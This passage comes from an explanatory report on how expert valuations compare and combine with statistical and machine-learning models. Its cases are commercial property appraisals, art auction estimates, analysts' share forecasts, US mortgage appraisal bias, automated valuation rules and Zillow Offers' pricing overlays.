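An owner could not have obtained all of this improvement at the time of the appraisal. The researchers mixed years when they divided the buildings into groups, so the trees that corrected a 2009 appraisal had been trained on other sales from 2009 and later. The average error for that year dropped from 22.8% to 12.8%, but sales up to 2008 would have contained little evidence of how far prices were about to fall. The trees also used market data from the months between the appraisal and the sale, which no appraiser could have had. In 2018, a quieter year, the error fell only from 8.5% to 8.0%.

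The researchers then measured which facts the trees relied on. Location accounted for nearly 40% of the improvement, mostly through latitude and longitude. The coordinates let the trees pick out small submarkets within a city that the appraisals did not fully reflect. For industrial buildings, the metropolitan area mattered more than the exact position.

The building's occupancy rate was also important. An appraiser may see an empty floor as a chance to find a tenant at a higher rent, while a buyer sees a risk. Deppner and colleagues cite earlier research that found appraisals overvalue vacant space on average. Recent spending on building work also mattered, although appraisers should have known about it. The same research found that some appraisers just add the cost of the work to the previous valuation, but a new $1 million lobby does not necessarily raise the price by $1 million. Whether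 the appraiser was in-house or independent made almost no difference.

These facts were in the owners' records or on a map. The appraisers gave them the wrong weight, and correcting the inputs cannot fix that.

Deppner and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the improvement to bias in the appraisals and the rest to changes after the appraisal date. This probably overstates the bias, because the facts they count as evidence of it include interest rates, employment and economic growth up to the sale. They also do not report how well the trees would value the buildings without an appraisal. The study therefore shows that a model can improve on appraisers' figures, but it does not show that using those figures makes the model more accurate.

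### Paintings: a better expert with predictable mistakes

Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues compared experts with a model that uses no expert input in *Biased Auctioneers* (2023). Before most art auctions, the auction house publishes a low and a high estimate for each painting. The seller and the house also agree on a reserve, the lowest price the seller will accept, which cannot exceed the low estimate. If bidding stops below the reserve, the painting goes unsold.

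The researchers trained a neural network on nearly a million paintings auctioned between 2008 and 2014. Its inputs included a picture of each painting, the artist, the size, the materials and the auction house, but not the estimate. They then tested it on nearly 60,000 paintings auctioned in 2015. This test is closer to real use than the one on commercial buildings, because every test sale came after the training data.

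| Valuation | Share of the variation in prices explained |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 67.7% |
| Neural network without the picture | 71.8% |
| Neural network | 74.2% |
| Auction house's estimate (midpoint) | over 90% |

The auction houses were much more accurate than the network. A quarter of the paintings sold for less than about half of the network's valuation, and another quarter sold for at least 43% above it.

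Aubry and colleagues nevertheless do not treat this as a contest between human and machine. The experts knew each painting's condition and previous owners, but the network did not. Bidders may also take the estimate as a guide to what they should pay, which would pull the price toward it. About a third of the paintings in the full data went unsold and so had no price. The researchers assigned them 75% of the low estimate, which ties their "price" directly to the estimate. On the other hand, an estimate is not always an honest forecast, because an auction house may set it high to win a seller from a competitor, or low to attract bidders.

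Even a much less accurate model can add useful information to an expert's estimate. When two paintings had the same estimate but the network's valuation of one was twice its valuation of the other, the one it valued more highly sold for about 8% more on average. This result comes from a regression that predicts the price from both figures and in effect gives the network a weight of about 12%. The network's valuation also helped to predict which paintings would sell. About 25% went unsold when it was high relative to the estimate, compared with more than 45% when it was low.

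The network was most useful for artists whose work sold for less, within a narrow range of prices, and who had many past sales. Unlike the auction houses' errors, its errors were larger for artists whose prices varied more. A formula could therefore give the network more weight for a minor painter whose landscapes resemble one another than for Picasso.

The auction houses' mistakes also persisted. Aubry and colleagues ranked paintings auctioned in 2015 by how each artist's earlier work had sold relative to its estimates. Paintings in the bottom quarter brought in about 21% less than their estimates on average, counting the prices assigned to unsold works, while those in the top quarter roughly matched their estimates. Some auction houses also kept setting higher estimates, relative to prices, than other houses did.

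The researchers then trained the network to predict the gap between price and estimate directly, much as Deppner and colleagues did with appraisals. It explained 6.7% of the variation in the gap, or 5.3% without the estimate as an input. When they also withheld the auction house, location and month, the figure dropped to 3.4%, and to 1.7% without the artist's name. This is much less than the quarter that Deppner and colleagues explained for buildings, but the network had to predict gaps in a later year and had no information from after the estimate.

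The network's predictions of these mistakes were also too extreme. When it predicted that one painting's price would be 20% higher relative to its estimate than another's, the actual difference was about 8% on average. A formula that adjusted for this would apply less than half of each predicted correction.

It is unclear how many of these "mistakes" were deliberate. The differences between auction houses suggest that some set estimates high or low as a strategy. The patterns for individual artists, which appear across houses, look more like the houses were slow to adjust. In 2015, for example, auction houses tended to set estimates too high for artists whose works had recently resold at poor returns.

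### Shares: two forecasters of similar accuracy

Experts and models are more evenly matched on share prices than on paintings. Analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which forecast what a share will cost in twelve months. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an "AI analyst" from three machine-learning models and compared its forecasts with about 820,000 target prices from 2001 to 2018.

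For each analyst's forecast, the AI made its own from public information available before the analyst made theirs, including company accounts, industry and economic data, and the tone of company reports. The researchers trained it on data from roughly the previous three years, or longer if those years included a market fall. They kept analysts' forecasts out of its inputs.

They then built a hybrid by adding analysts' forecasts to the inputs and retraining the models. The new inputs were the analyst's target, the average target from the previous 90 days, the average target among analysts with the smaller errors over the past five years, and information about each analyst's experience and employer. The models learned from past prices how much weight to give each input.

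The results changed between the 2022 draft and the 2024 published version. The published figures below come from Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), except the hybrid's win rate, which comes from a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect.

| | 2022 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| AI closer to the outcome than the analyst | 55.9% | 54.5% |
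| Hybrid closer than the AI alone | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Analysts' extreme errors that the hybrid avoided | 76.3% | about 90% |
| AI's extreme errors that the hybrid avoided | 32.2% | about 40% |

In the draft, the hybrid also beat the analysts in 57.8% of cases and the AI in 16 of the 18 years. A win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, so it does not show how much smaller the hybrid's errors were.

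Cao and colleagues also trained a model on the analysts' errors alone. Analysts tend to be optimistic, with a median target 8% too high. The researchers predicted each analyst's error and subtracted it from the forecast. In the draft, the corrected forecasts beat the AI's 48.2% of the time, which closed 69% of the gap between the analysts' original win rate and 50%. In the published version, they won 46.5% of the time, which by the same arithmetic closed only about 22% of the gap. Predictable bias is therefore probably not the main reason analysts lose to the AI.

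The AI by itself avoided about 77% of the analysts' extreme errors, roughly as many as the hybrid did, so the hybrid's result is less impressive than it looks. In the draft, an error is extreme if it is larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same firm over the previous three years. Analysts made such errors in 10.8% of cases and the AI in 12.4%, but both made one on the same forecast in only 2.5%.

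The hybrid's own rate of extreme errors is a more useful measure. It is about 9.9%, counting the errors the hybrid failed to avoid and the few it created. That is slightly lower than the analysts' rate and clearly lower than the AI's. In the published version, the hybrid avoided a larger share of the analysts' and the AI's extreme errors, so its own rate may be lower there.

Analysts added most to the hybrid for firms whose shares trade rarely, whose earnings fluctuate, or whose debts put them at risk. They also added more for firms with many intangible assets, such as research and know-how. An outsider can probably learn less about these firms from their accounts.

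Analysts who did better alone did not always add more to the hybrid forecast. Those at large brokerages beat the AI more often than those at small ones, but contributed no more to the hybrid. Analysts did worse against the AI when a firm published many announcements, but contributed no less to the hybrid. A lender deciding where to pay for an appraiser should therefore measure how much the appraiser's figure improves the combined value, as well as whether the appraiser or the model is more accurate alone.

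### Newer evidence on earnings forecasts

Ye (2025), in *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?*, compared analysts' forecasts of company earnings up to a year ahead with those of machine-learning models in 47 stock markets between 1985 and 2024. The analysts were still more accurate, although the models had improved faster and narrowed the gap. Analysts did better relative to the models in countries with more data and greater transparency. Ye suggests that good public information gives people more to interpret, such as whether a fall in profits is temporary.

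This does not necessarily contradict the results for share prices. Managers have some control over reported earnings and like to meet analysts' expectations, so an earnings forecast can partly make itself come true. Cao and colleagues chose share prices rather than earnings for this reason. The same concern applies to auction estimates that influence bidders, and to any other appraisal that affects the price it predicts.

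The models in both studies also learned from numerical data, apart from some measures of tone in the share-price study. Current language models can read a company's reports in full and would probably pick up some details that only analysts used to notice. Neither study shows how much analysts would add to such a model.

### Weights that come from the record

A formula weights each source by its accuracy on past cases. Reviewers can rarely do this, because they seldom see their past errors listed next to the model's. A formula trained on enough past cases would reflect how often large changes like those in Vienna make a valuation more accurate.

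Formulas can also use estimates from an expert who is less accurate than the model, as the stock analysts were. A manager who looked only at the win rates might have stopped paying the analysts.

The formulas differ, however, in how they treat an unusual opinion. Suppose a model values a house at $400,000, but a reviewer finds failing foundations and values it at $240,000. With the weights of 0.63 and 0.37 from the earlier example, the average is about $341,000, which is far too high if the reviewer is right. Deppner and colleagues' formula would start from the reviewer's $240,000 and probably change it by a few percent. It therefore preserves the expert's blunders as well as the expert's private information. The valuation in Vienna that was 72% too high would have stayed almost as far off, whereas the weighted average would have cut the error to about 27%.

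A more flexible model can learn when an expert who disagrees with it is likely to be right. Cao and colleagues looked at the forecasts on which analysts and the AI differed most. The AI's forecast was more often the better one for firms that published many announcements, and the analyst's was more often better for firms with many institutional shareholders. A model needs many large disagreements with known outcomes to learn this, and most lenders have few records of cases such as houses with failing foundations.

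### The need for past outcomes

Each of these formulas needed thousands of past prices. Deppner and colleagues started with 24 years of sales from a national index but excluded 45% of the buildings because of missing data or for other reasons. Retail, the smallest group with 836 buildings, had the least predictable errors. They also note that shops and offices vary more than apartments and warehouses, which makes them harder to learn from. A formula is therefore likely to work least well for unusual properties, where lenders most need help.

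The outcomes also come only from properties that sold. The owner of a building with a serious problem may keep it because no buyer will pay the appraised value, so that appraisal never enters the training data as an error. The auction study could partly allow for this because its data included paintings that failed to sell, but property records usually don't include buildings that failed to sell.

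An expert's record can go out of date, too. In the share-price draft, analysts beat the AI in 25.9% of cases in 2001 and 51.8% in 2010. A formula fitted to 2001 data would have given analysts too little weight by 2010. Training only on recent years solves this but leaves fewer cases to learn from.

The change may be partly because analysts had started to use similar tools. When satellite images of shop car parks became available, analysts who covered the affected firms improved relative to the AI, mainly if their employers had hired many AI specialists. The hybrid's advantage over the AI grew over the period, even though the analysts' forecasts and the AI's moved closer together, which could have left analysts with less to add.

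### Experts who know about the correction

The experts in these studies had no reason to respond to the formula, because it did not exist when they gave their figures. But an appraiser whose lender used such a formula would soon notice it. Suppose the appraiser's values are usually 5% too low, so the formula adds 5%. If the appraiser starts to aim 5% higher, the final values will be about 5% too high until the lender retrains the formula. An appraiser who wants a particular result could also cancel the correction by exaggerating in the opposite direction.

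Auction houses have even more reason to respond to such corrections. A house that sets low estimates to attract bidders would lose that advantage if everyone adjusted for the low estimates, and it might then set them even lower. Aubry and colleagues note that theory offers little guidance on which estimates auction houses should choose when they compete for sellers and both buyers and sellers react to the estimates.

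Experts may also put in less work if they think the formula will fix their mistakes. None of the three combination studies tested this, but Ye describes a change in analysts' incentives that had a similar effect. In 2018, a European Union reform, MiFID II, required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading fees. Analysts' pay and coverage fell sharply, and their advantage over the models shrank. The formula's weights would have been based on research from when analysts had more incentive to do it.

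A lender could reduce these problems by judging appraisers on their original figures instead of the corrected ones. An appraiser who aimed high to offset the formula would then gain nothing, and one who stopped inspecting houses carefully would have a worse record. This works only if the lender saves the original figure before anyone changes it and later compares it with a sale price that the appraiser did not know when valuing the house.

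## Mortgage appraisals in the United States

American mortgage appraisers usually know what a house is selling for before they value it. The buyer and seller agree on a price, the buyer applies for a loan, and the lender gives the contract to an appraiser, who inspects the house and writes a report. The lender then bases the loan on the contract price or the appraised value, whichever is lower.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 for a house and wants to borrow $320,000, or 80%. An appraisal of $400,000 or more changes nothing. But if the appraiser values the house at $380,000, the loan comes to 84% of the value. The buyer must then put down another $16,000, pay for mortgage insurance or persuade the seller to accept less, and the sale may collapse.

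Appraisals below the sale price are rare. In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) looked at 17 million loans acquired between 1992 and 2015 by Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The appraisal was above the sale price in 64.5% of cases, equal to it in 32.3% and below it in fewer than 4%. The last figure leaves out some low appraisals, because buyers and sellers often respond to one by cutting the price to match. Appraisals below the original contract price are about twice as common, but still make up well under 10% of the total. Fannie Mae concedes that it is unclear how far appraisals provide a meaningful check on risk.

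### The same house appraised twice

An appraisal that matches the price is not necessarily biased, since the price may be right. To measure the bias, Eriksen and colleagues needed appraisals by people who did not know the price, and they found them for homes that Fannie Mae had acquired through foreclosure. Fannie Mae hired a local appraiser to value each home before listing it. Once a buyer had signed a contract, the buyer's lender hired another appraiser, who knew the price. The researchers collected 8,533 such pairs of appraisals from 2012 to 2015. The two appraisals were at most six months apart, and nobody had altered the home in between.

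| | Fannie Mae's appraisers (price unknown) | Lenders' appraisers (price known) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the contract price | −1.0% | +4.0% |
| Below the contract price | 55.3% | 7.3% |
| Exactly at the contract price | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Within 10% of the contract price | 60.6% | 84.3% |

On average, the lenders' appraisers valued the same homes 5.7% higher. The gap falls to 4.2% after adjusting for a small rise in local prices between the two appraisals, and to 3.1% after also adjusting for differences in how the two appraisals described the home. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues put the gap at between 4.2% and 8.3%.

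The researchers could also see how the appraisers arrived at their values. An appraiser picks comparables, adjusts their prices, and weights the adjusted prices to reach a single value. The table shows how often the result of each step was at or above the contract price.

| Step | Fannie Mae's appraisers | Lenders' appraisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the chosen sales | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | 54% | 82% |
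| Final value | 45% | 93% |

Many of the foreclosed homes were the cheapest in their neighbourhoods, so the sales chosen for comparison were mostly of better homes, and the adjustments should have lowered the prices. Fannie Mae's appraisers did adjust them downward. The lenders' appraisers used fewer sales (3.8 on average, compared with 6.4 for Fannie Mae's), and their adjustments did not change the share of prices above the contract price. These appraisers nearly always gave more weight to the higher adjusted prices when a plain average fell short of the contract price, but rarely did so when it already reached that price. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, estimate that unequal weighting lifts an additional 23% of appraisals to at least the contract price.

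The bias shows up only across thousands of these reports. Each choice of sales and weights is defensible, so someone who read a single report would probably find nothing wrong with it.

The contract price is evidence of value, so an appraiser could reasonably give it some weight. But an even-handed appraiser would lower estimates above it as readily as they raised estimates below it, and the lenders' appraisers mostly raised estimates.

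Knowing the contract price made the appraisals more accurate by the usual measures, raising the share that came within 10% of that price from 61% to 84%. This doesn't help the lender, which already has the contract. An appraiser who copied the contract price onto the form would have an error of zero. Any test that scores reviewers against sale prices therefore has to hide those prices from them, as the researchers in Vienna did by barring their experts from sales databases.

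### A number and a reason to confirm it

The comparison has some weaknesses. Fannie Mae used the earlier appraisal to help market the home, so that appraisal may have influenced the contract price and been closer to it as a result. Foreclosed homes are also unusual, but Eriksen and colleagues found the same pattern in 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals, 92.4% of which were at or above the contract price.

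A harder problem is that the lenders' appraisers, unlike Fannie Mae's, knew the price and had a client who wanted the sale to go through. The repeat appraisals cannot separate the effect of knowing the price from the effect of the incentive. The 2019 paper has some evidence that the incentive mattered, because appraisers inflated values more when they often worked with the same loan officer or real estate agent.

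Reformers have tried to remove the incentive. Before 2009, lenders could choose appraisers directly, and some appraisers lost business after reporting low values. A code of conduct that took effect in May 2009 separated appraisers from the people who sell loans. Fannie Mae, its competitor Freddie Mac, their regulator and New York's attorney general had agreed on the code, and Congress extended it to all lenders in 2010. The share of appraisals at or above the price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, but was back at 96% by 2015. Either appraisers were still under pressure after the reform, or knowing the price is enough by itself to keep the share this high.

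Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested whether a listing price alone affects valuations when nobody has a sale to protect. They had estate agents and students tour the same house and value it, and gave different people different false listing prices. Both groups gave higher values when the listing price was higher, even though the agents valued houses for a living.

*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment with agents and students, in which the agents had an anchoring index of 67%. The index measures this pull as the difference between the average estimates of people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one, divided by the difference between the two numbers. At 67%, a listing price that is $30,000 higher raises the average estimate by about $20,000.

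A reviewer who sees an AVM's figure first is in a similar position. Without seeing the model's figure, the reviewer of the invented house would have valued it at $410,000. If the model's $375,000 had as strong an effect as those listing prices did, the reviewer would settle on about $387,000.

The analogy is imperfect because an AVM's figure, unlike a made-up listing price, usually contains good information. With the errors assumed earlier, the best weight on the model was 0.63, so moving two thirds of the way toward its figure would be close to ideal on average. But people are pulled toward a number whether or not it is accurate. The reviewer moves just as far toward the model on the house with the missing bathroom, which is the one the lender is paying them to catch.

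### Facts that two appraisers could not agree on

The usual argument for human review is based on the assumption that a person who visits a house will get the facts right. Eriksen and colleagues' pairs of appraisals are an unusually good test of this, because two appraisers visited each home and filled in the same form within a few months of each other.

The two appraisers of each home reported different numbers of bedrooms for 8.7% of the homes, and floor areas more than 1% apart for 59.4%. They agreed 60.1% of the time on a six-point scale for quality of construction, and 55.9% of the time on a similar scale for condition. The lenders' appraisers rated homes slightly better on both scales, but most of the disagreement had no consistent direction. Eriksen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear definitions.

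When two people count different numbers of bedrooms in the same home, at least one is wrong, unless they define a bedroom differently. The average appraiser therefore miscounted or used a different definition for more than 4% of homes. In the earlier example of 1,000 property records, a reviewer who wrongly changed 4% of the accurate ones did more harm than good. Appraisers who fill in a blank form may make more mistakes than reviewers who check an existing record, but a lender should probably ask for a photograph or floor plan before replacing the count on file with a reviewer's.

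Some factual errors in appraisals may be deliberate. The study *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* looked at homes that the same appraiser had used as comparables in more than one report. Some appraisers seem to have understated a comparable's attributes when the contract price of the home being appraised was higher than an AVM's estimate. Understating a comparable's attributes raises the appraisal. If an appraiser describes a sold house as 100 square feet smaller than it is and adjusts at $150 per square foot, the house's adjusted price goes up by $15,000.

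A reviewer can bias valuations even if every correction is true. Suppose the contract price of the invented house is $400,000 and the model's value is $375,000. A reviewer who wants the sale to go through will look for something worth $25,000, find the unrecorded bathroom and correct the record. If the contract price had been $370,000, the same reviewer might never have looked. Such reviewers would find the mistakes that lowered values and miss the ones that raised them, so the corrected values would be too high on average. A lender could check for this by comparing the number of upward and downward corrections.

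The misreporting study also suggests using the AVM differently, as a check on the appraiser. The AVM's estimate does not depend on whether the sale goes through, so a contract price far above it is a reason to read the appraisal closely.

### What inflated appraisals do to loans

Lenders care about inflated values because borrowers with little equity default more often. A buyer who puts down 5% on a house worth 4% less than its price has only about 1% equity, so a small fall in prices will leave them owing more than the house is worth.

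Eriksen and colleagues did not track how the loans in their data performed. They cite a study of Alaskan mortgages that found borrowers with inflated appraisals were more likely to default, and a study of refinancing loans that found a similar result. In the misreporting study, highly leveraged borrowers whose appraisals described comparables inconsistently were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments. These findings do not prove that the appraisals caused the defaults, since careless lenders may attract both weak borrowers and pliable appraisers.

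Fannie Mae's appraisers, who did not know the price, valued homes only 1% below it on average, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the average buyer overpaid by 4%. When appraisers know the price, the lender mostly loses a warning that it may be too high. Appraisers who did not know the price valued 55% of the homes below it, compared with 7% for appraisers who did.

Many of those lost warnings would have been false alarms. An unbiased appraiser who is unsure of a home's value will come in below a fair price about half the time, so a lender that acted on every low figure would disrupt many sound sales. This may be part of why appraisers confirm prices so readily. Appraisers must enter an exact dollar value on the form, and one who thinks a house is worth between $380,000 and $420,000 has little reason to pick $395,000 over a contract price of $400,000.

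Eriksen and colleagues therefore propose that appraisers report a range of values. They also suggest giving appraisers clearer, illustrated definitions of quality and condition, requiring them to weight high and low comparables symmetrically, and withholding the contract price from them.

When an appraisal does come in below the contract price, buyers use it to negotiate. Fout, Mota and Rosenblatt (2021), in *When Appraisers Go Low, Contracts Go Lower*, found that a low appraisal makes a price cut much more likely, even when the buyer could easily have afforded the larger down payment. For those buyers, learning that an expert thought the price too high was reason enough to ask for a lower one.

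### Models, desktop valuations and inspections

The most recent large comparison of full inspections with AVMs, which a lender might use instead of an appraiser, comes from Australia. *Digital valuations rival full inspections on accuracy* (Martin, 2026) reports that the property data company Cotality analysed about 1.17 million lending records from a two-year period. Cotality compared three of its own products with full inspections of the same properties, after adjusting for changes in the market. The products were an AVM, a desktop valuation (which needs no site visit), and SMARTval, which combines data checks with a professional valuer's judgment. As a benchmark, Cotality also compared pairs of full inspections by different firms.

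| Method | Within 10% of a full inspection, all properties | Properties worth $1.5 million to $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| AVM | 77% | 64% |
| Desktop valuation | 76% | 70% |
| SMARTval | 80% | 74% |
| Another full inspection | 78% | 73% |

Cotality sells the first three of these, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison is still useful because it shows that two professionals who both inspect a house differ by over 10% in more than a fifth of cases. If errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated, the valuers' rate of agreement implies an average error of about 4.6% for each of them, and the AVM's rate implies about 4.8% for the AVM. For the expensive homes, the same calculation gives 5.1% for the valuers and 7.1% for the AVM. Inspecting a house therefore seems to improve the valuation only a little for ordinary homes, but a fair amount for expensive ones.

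Those estimates are probably too low, because Cotality compared valuations with other valuations, not with sale prices, and so could not detect errors that both shared. The American evidence shows how valuations could come to share errors. If two Australian valuers had both seen the same purchase price or owner's estimate, they would agree more often without being more accurate.

Of these products, SMARTval comes closest to having a person apply judgment to a model's data, and it scored highest. But Cotality itself warns against concluding that SMARTval is more accurate than the others, because it had the smallest sample, about 48,800 assessments. Lenders may also send different kinds of property to different services.

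Refinancing allows a fairer comparison between American appraisers and AVMs, because there is no contract price for appraisers to confirm. *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024) cites earlier research by Williamson and Palim, which suggests that AVMs may be more accurate than appraisers for these loans.

### Neighbourhoods and race

The errors of appraisers and AVMs also differ between neighbourhoods. Zhu and colleagues cite a Freddie Mac analysis which found that appraisers were more likely to undervalue homes in majority-Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods than homes in White ones. Another study they cite found that the appraiser's race made little difference. Appraisers elsewhere nearly always confirm the agreed price, so sellers in these neighbourhoods miss out more often on a benefit that other sellers can expect.

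Automated valuation models (AVMs) work without an appraiser, but their accuracy also differs between neighbourhoods. Zhu and colleagues compared AVM estimates with sale prices in the Atlanta and Memphis areas. The AVM did not consistently undervalue homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Its errors there were smaller in dollars than in majority-White neighbourhoods but, as a percentage of the price, about twice as large. In Atlanta in 2009, the average error was 64% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 24% in majority-White ones.

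Much of the gap arises because an error of $20,000 is a larger share of a cheaper house's price. Homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were also more often in poor condition, judging by aerial photographs, and an AVM may have no record of their condition. Yet the gap remained in an analysis that accounted for condition and used machine learning.

Sending reviewers to the neighbourhoods where the AVM does worst would help a lender only if the reviewers' errors there were smaller than the AVM's, which Zhu and colleagues did not test. The researchers acknowledge that past discrimination may have lowered sale prices, which makes those prices an imperfect standard for such a test.

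Outsiders may also find the question harder to study. Goldstein and Squires (2026), in *Fair housing advocacy*, write that the Trump administration has repealed requirements to collect data on appraisals, though they see a chance to restore those requirements under a 2026 housing law.

### Who has to check what

The quality-control rule for AVMs applies to lenders and to companies that turn mortgages into securities. They must have policies to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, require random testing, and comply with anti-discrimination law. FHFA and the five other agencies that wrote the rule left the details to each institution. Some commenters on the draft wanted minimum standards for testing or standard confidence scores. The agencies declined because they expected the technology to change quickly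 and because lenders differ in size and risk.

The rule depends on how someone uses the model:

| Use of the AVM | Covered by the rule |
|---|---|
| A lender decides whether to grant or change a mortgage | Yes |
| Someone prepares an "evaluation", a simpler valuation allowed for some loans | Yes |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac decides whether to waive an appraisal | Yes |
| A licensed appraiser consults it while preparing an appraisal | No |
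| A lender checks a finished appraisal against it | No |
| A lender monitors its existing loans | No |

The agencies exempted appraisers because professional standards already require them to support their conclusions independently of the AVM. Eriksen and colleagues' results make that requirement less reassuring, because the lenders' appraisers could also support their conclusions, by choosing comparables, adjustments and weights that led to a number they already had. An appraiser could do the same with an AVM's figure, and the rule would not apply.

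A waiver removes the appraiser altogether. The lender submits the contract price, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac uses its own model to decide whether to accept it. In *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, McNamara (2026) reports that some lenders planned to rely on waivers when a new appraisal reporting format became mandatory in November 2026, because they feared delays and higher fees.

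Lawyers have criticised the rule's anti-discrimination standard. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Finalize Automated Valuation Model Rule* (2024) objects that regulators did not explain how to test an AVM for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Lenders might want that guidance because Zhu and colleagues found that the same AVM looks worse in majority-Black neighbourhoods if its errors are measured in percentages, and better if they are measured in dollars.

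The rule still appears to be in force. FHFA lists it as final, and according to congress.wiki, a House resolution to void it has not advanced since it was introduced in February 2025.

Professional standards make the valuer responsible for judging a model's output. The International Valuation Standards that took effect in 2025 allow valuers to use automated models, but a model's output does not count as a compliant valuation until a valuer has applied professional judgment to it. Members of RICS, the British-based surveyors' body, apply these standards in more than 140 countries. RICS's own standard on AI, in force since March 2026, requires members to assess whether an AI system's output is reliable, record that assessment in writing, and tell clients when they use AI.

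A written assessment lets a client challenge the valuation and hold the valuer responsible for it. But a valuer could fully meet both professional standards and still make the model's values less accurate. The American rule requires tests of the model, and the two professional standards require the valuer to use judgment. None of the three requires evidence that the valuer's review makes valuations more accurate.

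Regulators may soon have to judge the value of that review. An executive order of March 2026 directs them to consider wider use of desktop, hybrid and AI-driven valuations, although the order's immediate legal effect is limited (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). In August, banking groups asked regulators to raise the threshold below which a home loan needs no appraisal from $400,000 to $625,000, to let automated tools carry out the primary review of appraisals, and to expand the use of alternatives such as desktop valuations (ICBA, 2026).

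Appraisers objected in the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Coalition Letter to Banking Agencies*, arguing that any increase should rest on empirical evidence that fewer appraisals would not create unacceptable risks. That demand is reasonable and applies equally to the appraisals that lenders already buy. Fannie Mae could gather the evidence by withholding the contract price from a random sample of appraisers, then comparing their values and an AVM's with the contract prices.

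## Zillow Offers: analysts, an algorithm and a sales target

A mortgage lender loses money on an inflated valuation only if the borrower defaults. Zillow took a more direct risk from April 2018 to November 2021, when its Zillow Offers business bought houses at prices based on its own valuations, made small repairs and resold them. People in the trade call such companies iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". The oldest, Opendoor, started in 2014.

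Much of the public evidence on how Zillow set its prices comes from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which its shareholders filed in a lawsuit against the company. It draws on press reports and five anonymous former employees. The shareholders wanted damages and chose what went into the complaint, and no court has decided whether their account is true.

### From estimate to offer

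An offer usually started with the Zestimate. Pricing specialists adjusted it, and other models forecast how long the house would take to resell and how its value would change in the meantime. If the owner liked the initial offer, Zillow inspected the house, subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer. An owner who accepted could choose a closing date up to 90 days away, so Zillow sometimes fixed its price months before it could resell the house.

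The specialists and inspectors supplied information that the Zestimate lacked. According to an anonymous source in The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines*, the specialists helped resolve discrepancies between values and find valid comparables. Someone who looks closely at a nearby sale can see that it is a poor match, and an inspector can see stained carpets. A former acquisitions analyst described entering facts about a house into a spreadsheet, which an algorithm then used to calculate the offer. The analyst could also change other values there, so the job seems to have combined input corrections with overrides.

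Some rivals relied more on people. At RedfinNow, specialists reviewed the comparables for every offer and inspectors visited every home. Orchard, a smaller company, used people for about 30% of its valuation process and turned to them when it had too few comparables. In February 2021, Zillow instead began to use the Zestimate itself as an initial cash offer on eligible homes, which numbered about 900,000 by June.

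Zillow planned to earn its money from fees and aimed to keep its return on each home between -2% and 2%. On a $400,000 house, that allows an error of up to $8,000.

### Project Ketchup

In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow's offers were too low because house prices were rising faster than its models predicted. As a result, it resold homes at an average return of 5.5% before interest but bought only 1,856 that quarter. Its target was to buy 5,000 a month by 2024.

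Managers responded with Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor. The complaint, quoting *The Wall Street Journal*, alleges that Zillow's software began to add money automatically to the values that the model and the analysts had produced. One of these additions, the "gross pricing overlay", could add up to 7%. A former data scientist recalled a first round of about 4% around the start of June and an average total of 7% to 8% by July. The existence of the additions does not seem to be in dispute, since Zillow itself argued on appeal that it had not revealed its manual overlays until November 2021, according to a ruling in the appendix to its Supreme Court petition (Zillow (2026)).

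The former analyst saw additions of about $10,000 at first, then $75,000 on a house the analyst had priced at $800,000, and once $100,000. About a tenth of offers included an addition at the start, and 90% did by September. Analysts could not change the added amount in the spreadsheet.

Zillow also raised its offers by deducting less for repairs. In one former manager's markets, the average repair budget fell from between $8,000 and $10,000 to about $4,500. For the invented house, which the model valued at $375,000 until the reviewer found the second bathroom, the two changes would have worked like this:

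| | Before | During Project Ketchup |
|---|---|---|
| Value after the reviewer's correction | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Automatic addition of 7% | none | +$28,000 |
| Deduction for repairs | −$9,000 | −$4,500 |
| Final offer | $391,000 | $423,500 |

The reviewer's correction was worth $25,000, less than the amount added afterwards. If the reviewer had instead found a fault that lowered the value by $25,000, the later addition would have more than offset it.

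Analysts complained to the machine-learning team that the additions were too high, but the team insisted the additions were correct. The former analyst's manager did not follow up. Zillow also asked this analyst to find out why certain houses had not sold after 60 or 90 days. Each time, the analyst concluded that the house would have sold at the analyst's own price. The analyst was not a neutral judge of their own work, but these reviews did at least compare the original valuation with the outcome. By this account, they changed nothing. The analyst also complained that the additions hurt performance scores, which Zillow based partly on the accuracy of each analyst's valuations.

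Purchases rose to 3,805 in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. Inman (2021), summarising a *Business Insider* report, quotes an employee in southern California who said that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer. Executives had wanted between 50% and 60%.

On 18 October, Zillow said it would sign no new purchase contracts that year. On 2 November it closed the business, said it would lay off about a quarter of its workforce, and wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it had already agreed to buy.

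### Could nobody have predicted the prices?

Zillow said it could not forecast house prices accurately enough to run the business safely. Forecasting differs from estimating what a house is worth today, because an iBuyer needs to know the price several months ahead. A mistake about the whole market affects every house at once, so it does not average out over thousands of purchases. Zillow also said its error rate had been far more volatile than it expected, and its offers were indeed too low in the winter and too high by the summer.

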